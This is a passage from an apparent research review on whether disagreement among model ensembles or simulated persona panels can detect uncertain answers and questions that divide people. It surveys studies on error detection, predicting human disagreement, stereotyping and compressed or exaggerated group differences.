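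Machine-learning researchers use the same split of total entropy for ensembles, with models in place of personas. They call the within-model term aleatoric uncertainty (unpredictability in the answer itself) and the between-model term epistemic uncertainty (doubt about which model is right). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split as standard in several areas. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that both terms behave incoherently as measures of uncertainty and question whether the two kinds should add up to a total. The arithmetic still holds for any set of response distributions, but their objection is a reason to interpret each term with care.

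### How well disagreement detects a model's mistakes

The simplest test is to ask one model the same question several times without personas, which measures only the within-model part of disagreement. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 130 prompts, including school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with strict formatting rules. Each model answered every prompt five times, and the majority answer counted as its final answer. The final answer was wrong in 9.5% of cases when all five answers matched and in 61.6% when they didn't.

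Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right. In 40 of the 101 cases where the final answer was wrong, the model made the same mistake five times. Repeating the question cannot reveal such errors, however the answers are scored.

One remedy is to vary the question. In *DiverseAgentEntropy*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) gave each of five copies of one model, called agents, a different question that depended on the same fact. The agents then compared answers in pairs and could revise them. The final score was the entropy of the answers, with less weight given to agents that kept changing theirs. The researchers published a later version as *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (2025).

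Their original experiments covered five sets of factual questions. They measured how well each method detected wrong answers by AUROC, here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. AUROC rose from 0.79 with semantic entropy to 0.83 with the agents for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 0.69 to 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. These gains are modest for a method that needs many more model calls.

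In these experiments, between 11% and 33% of the agents' first answers were wrong, depending on the model and dataset, even on questions where all five agents eventually agreed on the right answer. Often the additional context had led the model away from the original question. A persona prompt also adds context, so a simulated nurse and a simulated jeweller might disagree about a fact only because one prompt disturbed the model's recall.

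The other caution is that discussion could erase the differences a panel is supposed to measure, although it may help a group find a fact. Agents did worse when they could see everyone's answers at once, and half of the errors the researchers examined in this setting arose because agents followed a wrong majority. A panel's designer should therefore record the votes before any discussion.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared five small open models from different developers on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation, summarisation and maths. They calculated how much a model's answers differed from one another and how much they differed from the other models' answers. The between-model term was the difference between these two figures. To keep the number of answers equal,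 they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five.

On average, the combined score detected errors better on every task. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.15, on questions that require several facts. With GPT-4o, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 on a separate set of short factual questions. The between-model term helped most when a model kept giving the same answer, which is where repeated questioning fails. The combined score helped less with deciding when to abstain. After the researchers discarded the least certain 20% of answers to the multi-fact questions, 69.2% of the rest were correct with the combined score and 66.2% with the single-model score. On questions about common misconceptions, the combined score did slightly worse, with 73% correct against 75%.

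The between-model term worked best when a question had one right answer. It did poorly on summarisation, where two models can write different summaries that are both good.

### How a panel differs from an ensemble

Independently trained models disagree without being told to, mainly where their training data didn't determine the answer, so their disagreement is evidence of a gap in what they learned. Personas, by contrast, differ because someone instructed one model to answer as different people. If a designer adds a flat-earther to the panel, the panel will split over the shape of the Earth, even though the model would answer correctly every time without a persona.

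Agreement among personas is weak evidence that the model is right, because they may all share its mistakes. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that the easiest way to get suitable variety in an ensemble was to use models from different companies. A panel built on one model lacks this variety because every persona relies on the same training.

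Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, measured this overlap. They gave three models 31 personas, from a literary critic to a taxi driver, and asked which of two stories was more like a third. Pairs of personas tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.39 among personas with a professional approach to texts and 0.46 among laypeople. Independent mistakes would have a correlation of about zero. Letting all 31 personas vote raised the accuracy of the best model, Gemma 3 27B, only slightly, from 71.9% to 74.5%, and took 31 times as many calls.

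In the same experiment, the feminist literary critic had the lowest accuracy of any persona, at 63.6% across the three models. The researchers suggest that this persona may have focused on features irrelevant to the task, or that its readings were valid but missing from the answer key. A test for model errors counts every departure from the key as a mistake, but a test of a panel should check whether real readers with that outlook would give the same answer, and whether the panel splits on the stories that divide real readers.

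A model's uncertainty about an answer is different from its prediction of how much people disagree. A model may be uncertain about the population of a small town, though nobody seriously disputes the official count. It may predict with high confidence that assisted dying divides the public. An assistant that confuses the two might present the town's population as a matter of opinion instead of looking it up.

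Model uncertainty and human uncertainty are loosely related, because an item that is hard to interpret can make both people and models uncertain. Across the 13 models that Riedler and colleagues tested, the median correlation between a model's entropy and human uncertainty was 0.24 when annotators judged texts and 0.15 when they judged images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations between 0.24 and 0.55 on two sets of images, and disagreement among eight vision models tracked human uncertainty only modestly better. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that models trained on the full spread of human labels tracked human uncertainty better than models trained only on the majority label.

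A designer can combine the two ideas by having several models simulate the same population. The spread of the simulated answers estimates how divided people are, and disagreement between the models gives some indication of whether to trust that estimate. Zerhoudi's *Wrong Together* (2026) tested the second part with six models, 60 survey questions and 12 countries. Each model repeatedly answered as a random person from a country, and Zerhoudi compared the average estimates with real survey results. He counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly off by more than ten percentage points.

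Disagreement between models was higher for an invalid estimate than for a valid one 71% of the time when the estimate was the share of people in a country who chose an answer, and 87% of the time when it was the difference between two countries. An assistant measuring how divided one population is needs the shares themselves, so the 71% figure is the relevant one.

Errors that all the models share explain much of the gap. They made up 58% of the variation in error, and disagreement does not reveal them because they move every model's estimate in the same direction. When such an error is the same in two countries, it cancels out when the countries are compared but still distorts each country's share. Zerhoudi estimated these errors from survey results in seven countries and subtracted them from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while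 the disagreement between the models did not change.

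## Can language models tell which questions divide people?

To test whether panel disagreement tracks human disagreement, researchers need questions that many real people have already answered. They can then calculate how divided people were on each question, do the same for the model, and check whether the two figures rise and fall together. Most studies have used short texts that annotators labelled for hate speech, offensiveness or emotion, and some have used opinion surveys. Many of these tests don't use personas, so they show how well a model can predict human disagreement but not how well a panel of simulated people would reproduce it.

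### Early attempts

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a single model to predict each annotator's label separately instead of the majority label. They used the spread of those predictions to measure uncertainty and checked how well it matched the annotators' actual disagreement. The model was in effect a panel whose members each imitated a real annotator, based on labels that person had already given.

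Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, trained language models to predict how many annotators would disagree with the majority, given the text and the annotators' demographic details. They then invented annotators with different combinations of backgrounds and checked how the prediction changed. The text itself was probably controversial if predicted disagreement stayed high for every combination, whereas a prediction that changed with the annotators' backgrounds suggested that the disagreement depended more on who was judging.

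Both methods need labels from real annotators before they can predict anything. An assistant has no such labels for a new question and has to work from a prompt.

### Predicting annotators' disagreement from a prompt

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of prompted models. It covers 60 setups, which are every combination of five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, two ways of obtaining a response distribution, and prompts with or without worked examples. One of its five datasets covers hate speech on the social network Gab, and three cover positive, negative and ambiguous emotion in online comments. The fifth is HelpSteer2, the collection of chatbot comparisons on which reward models failed to register disagreement.

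Every task was a yes-or-no question. If p is the share of annotators who said yes to a text and p̂ is the share that the model predicted, the two measures are:

Variance correlation = the correlation, across texts, between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂)

Distribution distance = the average of |p − p̂|

The measures can give different results. Suppose 20% of annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts 80%. Both variances are 0.16, so the model predicts the level of division correctly, but the distance is 0.6 because it predicts the wrong majority. An assistant that uses the panel only to decide when to defer could tolerate that mistake, so the variance correlation is the better test of a panel's basic purpose.

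The table shows variance correlations on 1,000 random texts per dataset. Each prompted model output the distribution directly in its answer. The two fine-tuned models are much smaller language models that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels.

| Task | Prompted models, average over sizes | Best prompted model | Better fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
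| Negative emotion | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The prompted models can predict what divides annotators, but only weakly. Even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in human disagreement.

Even a perfect predictor would not score 1 on these data. The researchers kept only texts with at least four labels, but four annotators will agree by chance on one in eight of the texts that split the population evenly. The fine-tuned models' scores give a rough idea of what is achievable. These models beat the best prompted model on four of the five tasks, so the texts contain usable signs of disagreement that the prompted models missed. On the fifth task, chatbot preferences, the fine-tuned models learned almost nothing,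 and prompting worked better.

Ni and colleagues also assembled up to 200 especially divisive texts per dataset, on which at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. The best prompted models were off by 16 to 18 percentage points on average. This is poor, since a program that always answered "half" would be off by at most 17 points on any of these texts. The models had no advance information that the texts were divisive, and they often failed to detect it.

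Asking for several viewpoints in the prompt doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) compared plain prompts with multi-perspective ones on 3,057 texts labelled for offensiveness, and the predictions differed on 973. Where the plain prompt correctly produced the majority label, "not offensive", the multi-perspective prompt often produced the minority label, especially on ironic texts. This brought the predictions closer to the spread of human labels, but the models still did poorly at capturing how annotators disagreed on ambiguous texts.

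### Stated and sampled distributions

A researcher can ask a model what share of people would say yes, or ask it for an answer many times and count the results. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods in 120 matched pairs of experiments. Asking for the share gave variances that correlated more strongly with the variance in people's labels in 95% of the pairs, and distributions closer to people's in 92.5%. On especially divisive texts, its distributions were closer in 98%. Repeated sampling was better at predicting the majority label, with asking for the share doing better in only 28% of the comparisons.

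This result may count against panels, which also collect answers one at a time, but the sampling used no personas. The model received the same prompt ten times, with an instruction to give the most likely human label. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would return the majority's label every time and show no disagreement. Persona prompts at least give the model a reason to vary its answers.

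### Why a well-calibrated model can miss disagreement

Many developers now train models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. To see how this affects predictions of disagreement, Ni and colleagues compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which have this training, with ordinary assistants built on the same base models. On especially divisive texts, the R1 models came closer to the human distribution than the ordinary assistants in only 9 of 50 comparisons. On random texts the results were mixed.

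Reasoning itself was probably not the cause. When the ordinary assistants reasoned before answering, they came closer to the human distribution in about 70% of comparisons. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. The researchers also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning centred on the labelling guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary model considered people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may lead a model to treat other questions as if they had one too.

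Other researchers have found that the same kind of training makes models better calibrated about their own answers. Ni and colleagues explain how both findings can be true. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post hateful, and the answer key records the majority's label. A model that labels the post hateful with 100% confidence matches the key, so its calibration error is zero. But anyone who read that confidence as a forecast of human agreement would wrongly conclude that all the annotators agreed.

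### SimBench: consensus questions and divided ones

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets from surveys and experiments with participants from more than 130 countries. The questions include moral dilemmas, gambles, political opinions and ratings of jokes. For each question, a model has to predict how the answers of a described group, such as "US-based Amazon Mechanical Turk workers", are distributed. The researchers tested 45 models.

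The score compares the model's prediction Q with the human distribution P and with a uniform guess U, which gives every option an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. Suppose two thirds of people support assisted dying and a model predicts three quarters. The prediction is off by 8.3 percentage points and the uniform guess of one half is off by 16.7, so the prediction is half as far off and scores 50. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than the uniform guess scores 0. The benchmark divides by the uniform guess's average distance across the whole dataset, because its distance on a single question is zero when people are evenly split.

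The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, most of the others scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Models did best on ordinary opinion surveys, which is encouraging for questions about topics like assisted dying. On conspiracy beliefs, manipulative personality traits and how funny jokes are, even the leading models often did worse than a uniform guess.

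These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. Larger models generally scored higher within each family. Across eight models, scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. Extra reasoning time did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score dropped from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason first.

The most important finding for a panel is that instruction tuning helped less as people disagreed more, and eventually hurt. The researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled from 0 to 1. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as entropy rose, reached zero at about 0.8, and then became a loss.

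On a two-option question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The questions on assisted dying and vaccines, each with a two-thirds majority, have entropies above 0.9, so they fall in the range where tuning tends to make predictions worse, even though opinion on them isn't evenly divided.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. They estimate that tuning directly raised scores by 6.5 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, but lowered them by 1.7 points by making predictions less varied. A difference in method may also have contributed, since the researchers read the base models' distributions from next-word probabilities but asked the tuned models to state theirs.

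Switching to a base model would not be an easy fix, because the best one scored only 15.9 overall on SimBench and base models are harder to instruct. The SimBench score measures errors in the predicted percentages, so it doesn't directly show whether a model correctly ranks questions by how much they divide people.

### Strongly opposed opinions

Some evidence suggests that models have particular trouble with the questions that divide people most. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, distinguished a wide spread of ratings from outright opposition. They grouped each text's ratings into low, middle and high, and calculated an opposition index:

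Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators who choose low, middle and high ratings. The index is 1 if half the annotators choose low ratings and half choose high ones, and 0 if either the low or the high group is empty.

One example is a comment that condemns men who call their girlfriends degrading names. Three annotators rated it inoffensive and two rated it offensive, presumably because it repeats the names. Nobody chose a middle rating, so the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

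Zhang and Çöltekin trained small neural networks to predict such ratings on three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The networks received each text as an embedding and learned from human ratings, unlike a chatbot answering a prompt. Their predicted variances had rank correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 with those of the human ratings, so they could broadly tell divisive texts from ones that raters agreed on. But the predictions clustered in the middle of the range. For texts whose true opposition index was close to 1, the networks predicted about 0.4.

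A threshold based on these predictions would have to be low to catch the most polarised texts, so it would also flag many mildly divisive ones. Detecting whether there is any disagreement at all is much easier. The networks did this on the toxicity data with an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of about 0.92. But a program that flagged every text would have scored the same, because around 85% of the texts had some disagreement.

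Zhang and Çöltekin suggest several reasons for the underestimates. Strongly opposed texts were rare in the training data, and with only a few annotators per text, one or two careless ratings can look like opposition. Some opposition also comes from annotators' ideology or experience, which a network cannot infer from the text alone. Personas could in principle supply that information, since each one includes an outlook.

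Simulated people often vary least on politically sensitive topics. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) used a model to predict individual respondents' answers to 133 questions from an American election survey. On sensitive topics, the model tended to predict nearly the same answer for everyone. For 40 of the questions, its predictions did not help tell respondents apart. These included seven of the nine questions on the Gaza conflict and five of the eight on Ukraine, as well as the 2024 presidential vote. By contrast, the model was 95% accurate on whether people were registered to vote. These results support the concern that models reduce the variation between people more on some topics than on others.

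### Differences between personas and hedging within them

Greco, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models can produce the same overall ambiguity in different ways. In *Staying with the Uncertainty*, simulated users filled in questionnaires before and after discussing an ethical dilemma with a model acting as a moral adviser. Open models matched human ambiguity because their simulated users took different positions, while closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, matched it because each simulated user hedged.

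A designer who scores only between-persona uncertainty would miss this hedging. Total entropy would include both kinds of uncertainty if each persona can express its doubt, for example by giving probabilities instead of a single vote. Persona prompts written as plain statements captured the initial range of opinions better than ones written as stories, but the stories led to more realistic changes of mind.

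Even when personas differ, their differences may not match those between the people they represent. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared pairs of human groups with the personas meant to represent them. In a faithful simulation, the groups that disagreed most would also have the most distinct personas. On public opinion questions and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the correlation between human disagreement and persona differences was weak or negative for most models. This tests which people disagree rather than which questions divide them, but a panel with the wrong people on each side of a question could get the total amount of disagreement right only by luck or because its errors cancelled out.

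Disagreement among different models has tracked human disagreement better, at least when the task is to interpret a text. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. Thirteen models without personas, three human coders and 165 crowdworkers applied the same written rules. The models disagreed more on texts that also divided the human coders. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so this evidence is more current than most.

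The three coders were the researchers themselves, though they worked independently and did not discuss hard cases. When they clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among the humans and between humans and models. This suggests that both kinds of disagreement came partly from missing detail in the instructions, as with the necklace. The result is weaker evidence about conflicts of values, such as those over assisted dying.

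Personas may add little to this signal. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), annotations from one model playing different expert personas had a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, of about 0.68 to 0.90, compared with only 0.48 to 0.64 for different models playing the same persona. Changing the model therefore altered the answers more than changing the persona did.

*OMIT the Action* (2026) uses disagreement among five personas with different moral philosophies to label scenarios by type of moral conflict. The paper tests whether models judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. Its scenarios came from a set already classed as highly ambiguous, so the personas' disagreement was used only to sort contested questions into types. An assistant would first have to distinguish contested questions from the rest, which is harder.

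### Panels against a direct question

Several researchers have found that asking a language model directly how people would split comes closer to human answers than simulating respondents. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, a single request to GPT-4o had less than half the error of simulating 100 personas.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from an American survey of about 60,000 people. They divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a member of the group, and separately asked it to state the distribution of the group's answers. The stated distribution was closer to the real one than the distribution of the 20 simulated answers was in 77% of the 1,680 cases.

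The difference was greatest for the spread of answers, which matters most to a panel. On average, the standard deviation of the repeated answers was 0.42 below the human figure, while that of the stated distributions was 0.04 above it. The stated distributions also reproduced how groups ranged from fairly uniform to divided. However, Gong and colleagues repeated one persona within each group. A panel that pooled liberals and conservatives would recover some of the missing spread from the differences between the two groups.

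Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used newer models and varied respondents. For each question, they prompted the model with the demographic profiles of about 100 real people, one at a time. In one version the model gave a single answer, and in the other it gave a probability for every option. They then measured how far the pooled results were from the real distribution using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

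| Model and survey | Single answers | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, US attitudes | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, US attitudes | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, values in 63 countries | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, values in 63 countries | 0.274 | 0.037 |

Both versions used the same profiles, so the improvement came from letting each simulated person express uncertainty, not from dropping the personas. A designer could keep the panel, ask each simulated person for probabilities instead of a vote, and average them. The average may still hide serious errors about particular groups.

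Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared asking a model directly for the distribution of answers with having it answer as 40 simulated people based on Turkish survey respondents. Across four scenarios, the most popular option averaged 36% when the model stated the distribution and 69% when the simulated people chose. The scenarios had no human benchmark, so these results show only how far the two methods differ. Özkan also tested both methods on a past national election, where the official result was known. The simulated people gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, but its true share was 42.6%. Moving only about 5% of the votes in the stated distribution would have made it match the official result.

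In a further experiment with 16 scenarios, the simulated people clustered most on questions with one sensible answer, and less on those that involved a trade-off between values or costs. That order would be useful to an assistant, but they also clustered on matters of taste, with 96% choosing the same option on a question about food. A panel like this could easily be unanimous about whether to choose gold or silver, even though the choice depends on the recipient.

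None of these comparisons directly shows which method better ranks questions from least to most divisive. Stated distributions can also overstate disagreement, which could cause false alarms. In Özkan's survey tests, they were about 26% to 37% more spread out than the human answers.

Özkan attributes the accurate election result to memory, because the outcome was well known before the model's training ended. If so, the test doesn't show whether the model can simulate voters. But memory is enough for an assistant that only needs to know whether a question divides people. If it remembers that polls show the public divided over assisted dying, it doesn't need to simulate anyone.

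Language models can rely less on memory when nobody has polled a question. Özkan tested whether predicted opinions respond sensibly to new information by adding a relevant detail to some prompts and an irrelevant one to others. The irrelevant detail shifted the average predicted opinion more (1.49 points on a ten-point scale) than the relevant one did (1.13 points).

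## How faithfully do simulated people represent real ones?

An assistant can recall polls on assisted dying, but users ask many questions that nobody has polled. A panel of simulated people could help with those only if its members disagree on roughly the same questions as the people they represent. Researchers usually check this by giving a model the profile of a real survey respondent or a demographic group and comparing the simulated answers with the human ones. They have found that simulated people are sometimes too alike, so a panel would miss contested questions, and that simulated groups are sometimes too far apart, which can make a question look contested when it isn't.

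### When simulated people are too alike

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used profiles of 100 people from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each profile listed details such as sex, decade of birth, education and religion. The researchers gave the profiles to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 and had each model answer 16 questions on gender, politics and religion as each person. On the gender questions, the models' answers matched the person's actual answer 30% to 42% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers describe overall accuracy as slightly better than random guessing.

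One respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education, agreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model's simulation of him strongly disagreed, with the explanation that he valued education equally for both.

To draw out more variety, the researchers had the models write several opinions typical of each trait, such as being male or having little schooling, before answering. On half of the questions, the opinions took the same side whatever the trait. The models wrote differing opinions on all the religion questions, 60% of the gender questions and only 15% of the political ones. Every simulated demographic group supported a government's right to keep people under video surveillance in public places. An assistant relying on such a panel would treat public surveillance as a settled matter. The researchers used only sixteen questions, though,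 and did not test reasoning models.

More recent work for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found a similar problem. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to portray some answers as nearly universal. Lowering the threshold would do little to catch questions with such answers, because their disagreement scores are already close to zero.

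Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, examined which questions simulated people answer least accurately. They used the LISS panel, a Dutch household survey in which the same people repeatedly answer questions on many subjects. For each of two tasks, they picked 500 respondents and built personas from what those people had reported before 2023. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted the same people's later answers. Some personas contained only 34 background facts, such as age, income bracket and household type. Others also included a summary of the person's earlier answers, and some of these added the earlier answers most closely related to the new questions.

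The table gives GPT-5.4's results on the survey's regular questionnaires, which cover subjects such as health, work, politics and religion. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and human answers, so lower is better.

| What the model knew about the person | Exact matches | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
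| Background and summary | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| Background, summary and related answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Personal information made the overall mix of answers much more realistic, but the model still got only about half of the individual answers right. Since a disagreement score depends on the mix, this result is fairly encouraging for panels.

The personas were most accurate on questions that people answered alike, and least accurate on subjective questions with varied answers and on people with unusual patterns of answers. This is partly to be expected, since a model that always picks the most common answer is right 90% of the time when 90% of people agree, and 60% of the time when 60% do. It is still a concern, because a panel is meant to find contested questions and needs people with less common views to do so.

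Simulated people can also be too alike in the concerns they raise. *DOCKET* (2026) tests whether models can reflect the comments that different groups submit on rules proposed by US agencies. Telling a model which group to speak for made very little difference. The researchers suggest that personas may have more effect in surveys because models were trained on more realistic survey answers from these groups. Human commenters concentrated on a few provisions of a rule, while the models spread their points almost evenly. The models agreed most with government and industry. An assistant that used such a panel to list the objections to a policy would probably leave some out.

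### When simulated groups are too far apart

Smith also reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. This exaggeration and the near-universal answers could have the same cause. Jang and colleagues found that a simulated person nearly always repeats one answer. If a model does this for a whole group, it turns a slight majority within the group into unanimity, and the groups then either agree completely or disagree completely.

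The table shows three invented cases, each with two groups of equal size.

| Case | Real share saying yes | Real variance | Simulated share saying yes | Simulated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups lean towards yes | 65% and 55% | 0.24 | 100% and 100% | 0 |
| The groups lean slightly apart | 55% and 45% | 0.25 | 100% and 0% | 0.25 |
| The model wrongly expects one group to say no | 95% and 85% | 0.09 | 100% and 0% | 0.25 |

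The panel fails to flag the question where both groups lean towards yes. It correctly flags the one where they lean in opposite directions, but shows a ten-point gap between them as total disagreement. The false alarm comes from a wrong stereotype about one of the groups. If the model gets each group's majority right and the groups are equal in size, an even split in the panel means at least a quarter of real people take each side. Near-consensus questions therefore produce an even split only when the model misjudges a group or the designer gives a small minority too many seats.

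There is good evidence that models stereotype people. In the American survey that Chen and colleagues used, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among simulated people. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for simulated ones. In the international values survey, a person's country had too much influence on the answers simulated by the two Claude models and the larger Llama model in nearly every case.

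These percentages measure how well politics predicts the answers, not how far apart the answers are. If every simulated liberal rates their confidence in banks at 3 out of 5 and every simulated conservative rates it at 4, politics explains all the variation, but the panel hardly disagrees. The percentages are therefore only indirect evidence of false alarms.

They are stronger evidence that a panel would exaggerate how firmly groups oppose each other. Suppose 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives say yes. The difference between the groups accounts for 16% of the variance, and disagreement within each group accounts for the rest. If every simulated liberal says yes and every simulated conservative says no, the difference between the groups accounts for all of it. The total score is 0.25 in both cases, but the assistant would see two unanimous groups when 30% of each group actually agrees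 with the other group's majority.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey, on 52 attitude questions. It measures constraint, or how strongly a person's opinions on some questions predict their opinions on others.

One of their measures is the share of all variation that falls along a single axis, the one that best summarises the answers. The other uses the determinant of the table of correlations between questions. For two questions whose answers have a correlation of r, the determinant is

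1 − r²

It is 1 when the answers are unrelated and 0 when one answer fully determines the other. The same idea extends to 52 questions.

Simulated people showed substantially more constraint than real ones, meaning that their opinions on different issues were more closely linked. Adjusting for the demographic traits in the persona prompts reduced constraint far more among the simulated people, so those traits explained more of their constraint. The models also overemphasised the main axis of opinion and missed secondary ones.

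A panel with this fault would tend to divide along the same political line on many questions, but people's views on assisted dying don't have to follow that line. A conservative who distrusts the state might support legalisation, and a left-wing disability campaigner might oppose it. If simulated conservatives and progressives all give the answers expected of their group, the panel could still split, but it would leave out some of the reasons people have for taking each side.

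Other evidence confirms that a simulated person's opinions predict one another too well. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a median correlation between pairs of opinions of 0.127 among real people, 0.476 for Claude Opus 5, and between 0.64 and 0.70 for three open models. As the title suggests, part of the problem may be that a model can see its earlier answers when it writes each new one, which encourages consistency. Asking each simulated person a single question in a fresh session would avoid that source of error, but stereotypes in the model would remain.

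*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should count it as a failure when synthetic data has a cleaner structure than human data. This warning is useful to anyone inspecting a panel by eye, because coherent characters look more convincing than real respondents, who often hold inconsistent views.

### The error changes with the topic

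Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that whether models shrink or exaggerate group differences depends on the topic, so a designer can't apply one correction to every topic. The study compared persona-prompted answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. It covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

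The models rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, they erased differences found in the surveys. On others they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. The models sometimes differed in how they misrepresented the same group on the same question.

Ratto also compared the models with a crude alternative that gives every group the survey's average answer, and the alternative was more accurate. This can easily happen when the real gaps between groups are small. If 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, the average of 50% is off by five points for each. A model that guesses 75% and 25% is right about which group is higher, but it is off by 20 points for each.

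The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because the average is available only after someone has run the survey. An assistant that assumed every group held the average view would also never detect a difference between groups. Still, the result means the group differences in the models' answers added more error than they removed. Accuracy was lower for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job. Including simulated members of these groups on a panel therefore doesn't ensure that the panel represents their views.

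*Population Fidelity* (2026) shows how much the error can vary between questions. The researchers tested six open models with two ways of collecting answers and GPT-5.6 Terra with one, which makes 13 combinations per question. For each combination, they divided the size of the differences between simulated groups by the size of the differences between real groups. A ratio below 1 means the model compressed the differences, and a ratio above 1 means it exaggerated them.

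| Question | Combinations that compressed | Combinations that exaggerated | Range of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 13 | 0 | 0.08 to 0.95 |
| Political ideology | 13 | 0 | 0.07 to 0.89 |
| Religious attendance | 7 | 6 | 0.29 to 1.68 |
| Social trust | 10 | 3 | 0.26 to 1.56 |

Compression was much more common than exaggeration, which suggests that misses are a bigger danger than false alarms. But a panel can seem to have the right amount of disagreement, with a ratio near 1, even when the model makes the wrong groups differ.

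### Do more detailed personas help?

A designer might try to avoid stereotypes by using digital twins, which are personas based on detailed information about one real person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Toubia and colleagues found that twins reproduced people's answers with 75% accuracy, but generic personas with only demographic details did just as well. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2. Detailed information improved that correlation, which was higher than that of conventional machine-learning methods that needed additional data.

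A model can have high accuracy but low correlation because people give similar answers to many questions. If it predicts the usual answer for everyone, it will often be right, but its predictions don't identify who will dissent. In that sense, the improved correlation matters more for a panel than the unchanged accuracy.

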